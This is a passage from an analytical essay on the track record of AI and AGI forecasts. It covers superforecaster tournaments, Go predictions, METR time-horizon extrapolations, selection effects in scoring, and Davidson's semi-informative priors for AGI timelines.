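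But the experts on green technology made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may have had the confidence specialists usually have in their own subject and been lucky that AI advanced quickly. Across all topics, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

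Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Combining forecasts helped a good deal, but even the group medians did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People score well on such questions by expecting little to happen. The same habit would lead them to predict that AGI is far away, and their good scores would not be evidence for that prediction.

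The institute compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold noticeably different views from the least accurate. The tournament therefore doesn't support the claim that good forecasters reject a high risk from AI, or the claim that they accept one.

The correlation does not show that forecasting skill fails to persist, because it concerns opinions about 2100 and nobody yet knows which are correct. Even if the best near-term forecasters had all agreed about AI risk, they might all have been wrong. The institute also compared accuracy with risk estimates, not AGI dates, and a person can expect AGI in 2035 and think it will be harmless. A better test will come in 2030, when the next set of questions comes due. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed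 by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

Waiting may not help as much as the organisers hope, because people who disagree about the distant future often agree about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the published paper on the tournament, found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. It suggests that people look for evidence to confirm what they already believe when they are less at risk of soon being proved wrong. A more charitable explanation is that the two sides disagree only about what happens later. Either way, both sides could be right about 2025 without that showing which is right about 2100.

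The Forecasting Research Institute later tried to solve this problem by asking 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find questions that would separate their views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, but they at least wrote down in advance what would count as evidence.

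Some teams in the tournament also used the argument from broken promises to support later AGI dates. The reasons Hadshar lists include the poor record of AI forecasts, Kurzweil's mistakes and an "optimistic bias" on Metaculus. Nobody can tell how much this argument influenced the superforecasters, but they underestimated AI on all four results in the table. The Metaculus crowd, which those teams considered too optimistic, did better than the superforecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's small comparison for 2023.

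### Do the errors share a cause?

The argument from Go is most convincing when an AGI forecast repeats an identifiable mistake from a Go forecast. David Levy, for example, predicted 2035 for the Go milestone mainly because nobody could write down what strong players knew. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 because nobody can write down common sense is repeating Levy's reasoning, so his error counts directly against that date. But it doesn't count against someone who thinks AGI is far away because programs will run out of text to learn from, one of the worries raised in the tournament.

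Go forecasts were also too late because forecasters failed to foresee DeepMind's spending, but that mistake is less likely to recur. AI companies now spend enormous sums, so current trends already reflect that spending. Forecasters who extend those trends assume that spending will keep growing, and if that growth stops, their forecasts will be too early. Some of the tournament's teams gave this reason for expecting AGI later.

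The four AI errors in the tournament could share a cause with errors about AGI, depending on how AGI comes about. Language models were behind the surprises on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so a person who underestimated the models was likely to be wrong on all three. That person's AGI date is probably also too late if better language models are enough for AGI, but it may be fine if AGI needs some quite different invention. People with short and long timelines disagree about which of these is true, and the record of past forecasts can't settle it.

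### From Go ranks to time horizons

Forecasters who extend trends also have to decide how far the trend must go, a problem that has changed little since Go. People who extrapolated the ranks of the Go program Zen roughly agreed on how fast it was improving but not on how much further it had to go. Forecasters of AI programming now extend METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, and have to decide how long a horizon is enough.

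The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, its milestone for the full automation of coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4. His median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

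If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the waiting time is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target horizon and the current one. Suppose, for illustration, that in April 2026 the best system completes 80% of tasks that take a person two hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon is 1,000 times longer and takes about ten doublings. At four months per doubling, AI systems would reach it in 40 months, around August 2029. A three-year horizon is 3,000 times the two-hour starting point and takes about 11.6 doublings, or 46 months, until February 2030.

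| Doubling time | One-year horizon required | Three-year horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2029 | February 2030 |
| 4.5 months | January 2030 | August 2030 |
| 5.5 months | November 2030 | July 2031 |

Kokotajlo's change of mind about the required horizon therefore shifts the date by about six months in this example, if horizons double every four months. His change to the doubling time shifts it more, by about fifteen months for a one-year horizon. If the present horizon were one hour instead of two, every date in a row would move later by one doubling time.

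Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than these. His group's model doesn't apply the formula directly, but uses time horizons to work out how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs. He also changed several inputs at once, including newer measurements from METR, so we can't tell from the table how much of his actual shift came from each.

Eli Lifland, who works on the same model, now assumes that horizons double every 4.5 months. In the table, the difference between his rate and Kokotajlo's moves the date for a one-year horizon by five months, but Lifland's median is mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. Most of their disagreement must come from something other than the present rate. The project does not say how much of the disagreement comes from the required horizon.

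Go forecasters could use handicap games to measure how far programs still were from the top human players, but no equivalent measure exists for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. He may well be right, but another expert could use the same model and leave the requirement at three years.

The trend also has to extend much further than Zen's did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. A working year is 250 times as long as an eight-hour task. In August 2026, perhaps because of these problems, the AI Futures Project added other ways to forecast coding automation, based on how much AI speeds up developers and how much money it earns.

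A horizon also depends on how reliable the system has to be and on which tasks people test. Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026, on programming tasks that are easy to check, AI will have a 50% success rate on tasks that take people years or decades, but a 90% success rate only on tasks that take closer to hours or days. If we take these as two working years and one working day, they differ by a factor of 500, or about nine doublings, which would take three years at four months each. Two people who accept the same data and trend could therefore disagree by three years about when AI will reach a given horizon, because one requires 90% reliability and the other only 50%.

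None of these disagreements can produce a date like 2090. If the required horizon were a hundred working years instead of one, the date in the example would move only to late 2031. Putting an Automated Coder in 2090 would require horizons to take more than six years to double, on average, instead of four months. People who expect AGI that late must believe either that the trend will stop or that it measures the wrong thing. If they are mistaken, their error is different from that of some Go forecasters, who accepted the trend but misjudged the remaining distance by a few steps.

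## How should a track record be scored and weighed?

Most people who assess old AI forecasts already know how they turned out. That makes it easy to tilt the result without meaning to, for instance by choosing predictions that became famous, or by reading a vague one in whichever way makes it wrong. A fair assessor would follow six steps, doing as much as possible before looking at any outcome:

1. Fix the list of forecasts, or a rule for choosing them.
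2. Include every forecast on the list that has come due.
3. Write down what will count as the event happening.
4. Score the stated probabilities, not only the dates.
5. Compare the score with that of a simple rule that needs no expertise.
6. Count forecasts that share a cause as fewer than their number.

An argument about the funder Open Philanthropy shows why the list has to come first. In an online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant accepts that around 2020 the organisation's median was about thirty years away. But he recalls that only one of its reports gave that figure, while another gave a much longer timeline and a third a much shorter one. If AGI arrives in 2035, a critic could score Open Philanthropy on the longest timeline and a defender on the shortest. Neither side can score the thirty-year median yet, because rapid AI progress since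 2020 doesn't by itself make a median of 2050 wrong.

The safest predictions to score are those that forecasters wrote down themselves, in advance. After language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper used a Planned Obsolescence post to urge experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025 straight away. Even with forecasts registered in advance, some questions can't be scored. Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023. The other 42 were still open or had unclear outcomes, and there is no reason to assume that forecasters did equally well on those.

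Rules for deciding whether a forecast came true matter most when its wording is loose. When Stuart Armstrong reduced 95 AI predictions to single years, he had to decide whether "during this century" meant a range or an end date. A prediction made in 2000 would be recorded as 2050, the midpoint, if read as a range, and as 2100 if read as an end date. Armstrong and Sotala also recommend judging a layperson's prediction without knowing who made it, or at least asking whether it would seem as convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. The same precaution would help in judging whether a vague forecast by a disliked futurist came true.

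Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives an example of a well-specified forecast. He asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One predicted that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs were then scoring 50% to 60%. A breakthrough came a few months later but did not reach 80%. Anyone who remembered only the expert's confidence and the breakthrough would count this as another failed prediction, although the forecast still stood at that point.

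If a forecaster gave only a date, an assessor can record how early or late the event came, but cannot compute a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Even a good score means little until it is compared with that of a simple alternative. Alexander describes an analysis in which Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasters beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The advantage on AI questions was therefore 70% of the overall advantage, although Alexander writes that it was only about half as large. The comparison shows that the forecasters knew something about AI, but it does not show that AI is unusually difficult to forecast, because the AI questions may have been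 harder.

The last step is to allow for shared causes. A rule of thumb from statistics gives the number of independent forecasts that *n* related ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the forecasters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent forecasts. The surviving predictions about computer Go are an extreme case because they all concern one event. If DeepMind had taken up Go and won five years later than it did, every forecast's error would have shifted by five years in the same direction. Ten such predictions can show that Hsu did better than Levy, but they provide little more evidence than a single prediction about whether experts usually predict dates that are too late.

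### Two selection effects

Until AGI exists, every predicted date for AGI that has passed was too early, however skilled the forecaster. A forecast of 2100 can be proved wrong before 2100 only if AGI arrives sooner.

Suppose that AGI arrives in 2040, and that in 1990 a hundred people each forecast a different year from 1991 to 2090. Their forecasts are almost evenly balanced, with 49 too early and 50 too late. But by the end of 2026, 36 of the dates have passed, all of them too early, and nobody can yet tell which forecasts are too late. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were also all too early, as any prediction that had failed by 2012 had to be, because AGI had not arrived. Each failure counts against a person who was nearly certain of the date, but we can't infer how forecasters lean from the lack of errors in the other direction.

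A track record that counts only milestones AI has already reached overrepresents forecasts that predicted too late a date. A task that AI completes ahead of its forecast date enters the record at once, while a task that remains unsolved is left out, even if its forecast date passed long ago.

This happens even to a perfect forecaster. Suppose she correctly gives each of many tasks a 50% chance of being completed within five years. Half are completed in the first five years, half of the remainder in the next five, and so on. A critic who examines only the completed tasks will find the following:

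| Years since the forecast | Tasks completed | Share of those completed before her date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 75% | 67% |
| 15 | 88% | 57% |
| 20 | 94% | 53% |

For the first five years, she seems to be wrong in the same direction every time. Her apparent bias disappears only as the last tasks are completed.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers contains both distortions. The table below sorts its 32 tasks by when researchers thought AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do them. The dates and outcomes are the ones Alexander published in mid-2023.

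| Even-odds date | Tasks | Done before it | Done that year | Done after it, or overdue | Not yet due or not graded since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| After 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Researchers seem too optimistic if we count only the nine dates before 2023, but too pessimistic if we count only the 11 completed tasks. Eight of the nine dates were too early, three of them by a year or less. (Alexander's summary counts six forecasts as too early, but his table has eight.) Of the completed tasks, six were done before their date and only three after it.

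All six forecasts that proved too late were for 2026. Nine other tasks had the same forecast date but were still undone in 2023, so nobody could score them until they came due. If AI had done just one or two of those nine by mid-2026, seven or eight of the 15 tasks would have been done before their forecast date, as we would expect if the forecasters were unbiased. Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey is an even stronger example of scoring too early, since he did it before any of the dates had arrived.

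The remedy is to choose one day and score every forecast by the probability it implied that the task would be solved by then, as Levermore did for February 2023. Unsolved tasks then count as much as solved ones. Tasks forecast for a distant date count too, since a forecaster who expects a task to be solved in 2051 still gives it some small chance of being solved by 2026.

### Famous mistakes outside AI

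People who think experts tend to overestimate how long advances will take often cite older examples, and Yudkowsky's essay includes three of the best known. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting net energy from splitting atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

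People retell these stories because the experts were wrong. A good anecdote needs an eminent person, a confident remark and a quick reversal, ideally by the same person. Nobody would repeat Wright's remark if he had said "fifty years" and flown in 1951. Someone arguing the opposite could collect other stories, such as the joke among energy experts that fusion power is always thirty years away.

Only Wright's remark is a forecast with a date. Rutherford gave no date, and Fermi gave a 90% probability that something was impossible. A calibrated person is wrong about one in ten claims made with 90% confidence. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. That would be a better parallel to AGI, but Yudkowsky says he did not keep the citation.

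The anecdotes show that someone at the front of a field can be wrong by decades just before a breakthrough. Wright was as well informed about flying machines as anyone alive. But the anecdotes don't show how often such errors occur, because nobody has listed all the times an inventor predicted that a breakthrough was fifty years away.

Yudkowsky draws a more cautious conclusion from his examples than many people who cite them. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it was. He argues that not seeing how to build something feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, and he thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. If so, someone who predicts AGI in 2090 shouldn't be confident either that it won't come in 2030 or that it will come before 2090.

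### How much an early arrival proves

A made-up example shows how much each kind of evidence is worth. Suppose that experts are either unbiased, in which case half of all events arrive before the median forecast, or lean late, in which case 80% do. For each result, multiply the odds that they lean late by

chance of the result if experts lean late ÷ chance of the result if they are unbiased

Each event that arrives before its forecast date multiplies the odds that experts lean late by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and each event that arrives after it multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. For seven early arrivals out of ten, the multiplier is 1.6⁷ × 0.4³, or about 1.7. The last column below shows the result for someone who starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that experts lean late.

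| Evidence | Multiplier | New chance that experts lean late |
|---|---|---|
| One event, chosen at random, arrived early | 1.6 | 35% |
| Seven of ten events arrived early | 1.7 | 36% |
| Nine of ten events arrived early | 27 | 90% |
| One event, chosen because it arrived early | about 1 | about 25% |

If seven out of ten events arrive earlier than experts predicted, that is hardly better evidence that experts tend to predict dates that are too late than a single early arrival would be. If experts did have that tendency, events would seldom arrive after the predicted dates, so each late arrival offsets the evidence from almost two early ones. When nine out of ten arrive early, there is only one late arrival to offset the rest, and the evidence is strong.

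An event chosen because it arrived earlier than forecast is almost no evidence that experts are biased. A critic who searches twenty AI milestones for such an event is practically certain to find one even if the experts are unbiased. The same problem arises when someone searches predicted AGI dates that have already passed for ones that were too early.

AlphaGo's victory should probably get a multiplier between 1 and 1.6. In its favour, people already saw Go as the next test for computers in 1997, so nobody picked it afterwards from a long list of games. But people cite it much more often than other milestones, partly because it came as a surprise. It is also unclear whether the victory came earlier than the median forecast, since nobody surveyed the field beforehand and several specialists had predicted dates close to the actual one.

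The multiplier of 27 shrinks if the ten forecasts are related. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten forecasts carry only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones. A rough way to allow for this is to raise the multiplier to the power of 1.8 ÷ 10, which reduces it from 27 to about 1.8. This correction matters for the 2022 survey, because ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast.

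### Shifting a date or widening its range

The argument from broken promises would move every AGI forecast later, while the argument from Go would move every forecast earlier. Another possible correction is to keep each forecast's median date and widen the range around it.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance by 2042, 50% by 2058 and 90% by 2090. These dates are 16, 32 and 64 years away, so her 10% and 90% waits are half and twice her median wait. In the table, shifting shortens all three waits by 25%, and widening changes the 10% and 90% waits to a quarter of the median and four times the median. The last two columns assume that errors follow a bell curve when measured as ratios.

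| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance by 2036 | Chance after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2042 | 2058 | 2090 | 2% | 6% |
| Shifted earlier | 2038 | 2050 | 2074 | 5% | 2% |
| Widened | 2034 | 2058 | 2154 | 14% | 22% |

Widening a forecast raises the chance of AGI within ten years more than shifting it does, although widening doesn't change the median. A person who cites AlphaGo to argue that AGI could come much sooner than experts expect may therefore be right, but widening also makes it more likely that AGI won't arrive this century.

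To decide between the two, separate the average error of past forecasts from their scatter. Call the average error, or bias, *b* and the typical scatter around it *s*. The expected squared error of a new forecast is

b² + s² without a shift, and (b − d)² + s² after shifting the date by d

If forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late, *b* is zero and shifting the date by *d* only adds *d*² to the error. Scatter in their forecasts is a reason to be less certain about the date, but not to move it earlier or later.

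Even if past forecasts were biased, shifting current timelines to correct for the bias helps only when the bias is larger than the error in estimating it. An estimate from *n* independent forecasts will be off by about *s* ÷ √*n*, where *s* is the typical spread of the forecasts' errors. If *s* is ten years, a shift based on a single event helps only if the bias is more than ten years, while a shift based on 25 independent events helps if the bias is more than two. The surviving Go forecasts count as roughly one independent event.

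Attempts to measure bias in AI forecasts have produced little usable evidence. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI that found weak and inconclusive evidence of bias. This isn't surprising, because if each of 64 independent results is equally likely to fall above or below the median, the share falling above will still range from about 38% to 62% in nineteen cases out of twenty. Levermore found that shifting the 2016 researchers' predicted dates in either direction made the score worse.

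Forecasts could also plausibly be biased in either direction. Yudkowsky argues that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, whereas most forecasters judge by their own knowledge and by how hard the work feels with present tools, which would make their dates too late. The selection of optimists that AI Impacts described would make published dates too early. Both biases may well be real, but their net effect can't yet be measured because there is no actual AGI arrival date to compare the forecasts with.

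The case for widening the range of a forecast is much stronger. Because AI predictions disagree so widely, Armstrong and Sotala saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any of them. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on their mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. People become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts AGI has had that feedback. They add that people can predict the results of steady work fairly well but not when a new idea will arrive, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will solve a famous problem. Someone who thinks AGI needs unknown discoveries should therefore use a wider range than someone who thinks it needs only more computing power.

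A range can also be too wide to be useful. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for about fifteen years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, but he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". That range was honest and almost impossible to refute, but it did little to help readers decide what to prepare for. A range should be as wide as past errors justify, but nobody has measured those errors well for forecasts of fifty years or more.

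A third response to a poor track record is to give the forecasts less weight and other evidence more. If the forecaster's original range gives AGI a 2% chance by 2036 and an independent method gives 10%, a reader who trusts both equally would estimate 6%. The other method might be an extrapolation of current trends, or a calculation based on how long researchers have already tried to build AGI.

### Counting failed years instead of failed predictions

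Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the last of these approaches in a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

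This calculation doesn't use Herbert Simon's forecast of 1980. The absence of AGI in 1980 is evidence that AGI is hard to build, and it is the same evidence regardless of how many people agreed with Simon. The failed forecasts are evidence about the forecasters, whom Davidson's method ignores.

In its simplest version, each year is one attempt, and

chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

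where 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year of research and *n* is the number of years that have failed since. The remaining term, *v*, sets how quickly failure lowers the chance. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, because it works as if one had already seen that many successes before the real attempts began. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates its effect with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 followed by 100 failed years. If *v* is 1, the chance falls to 1 in 200, but if *v* is 10, it falls only to 1 in 110.

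Laplace's rule, which Grilo used as a baseline, is the special case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Using it in 1956, the founders of AI would have assigned a 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Davidson considered this absurd because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

He chose *N* from the history of other technologies instead. One comparison was a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had pursued and reached. The median time to reach them was 75 years. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, but called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

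The table applies his formula to the present, with *v* set to 1 and 2026 counted as the seventieth year without AGI.

| First-year chance | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 1% |

For someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower that chance by only about a fifth. That person would have begun with an 81% chance that AGI would not exist by now, so its absence is no surprise. The low figures in the last column come mostly from the starting assumption that AGI is very hard. Davidson also concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036. This makes the argument from broken promises much weaker, at least when people use it to rule out AGI in the next decade.

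In 2021, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. Counting only calendar years gave 4%. His overall figure is higher because he also counted attempts by growth in research effort and computing power, which would mean many more attempts in the coming years. His central estimate for 2100 was only 20%.

The main objection is that the method leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching, which Davidson acknowledged some people would consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It may now make them too low, because the isolated person imagined in the method doesn't know that language models can write software.

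He also assumed that each attempt has the same chance of success, so that, leaving aside the growth of the field, a year's work in 1957 was as likely to produce AGI as a year's work today. To test this, he built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave AGI a far lower chance in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple formula's. The estimates were this close because the models included no information about how many steps remained. Someone with good reason to think that most of the steps are done should expect AGI sooner than either kind of model implies, or later if they think hardly any are done.
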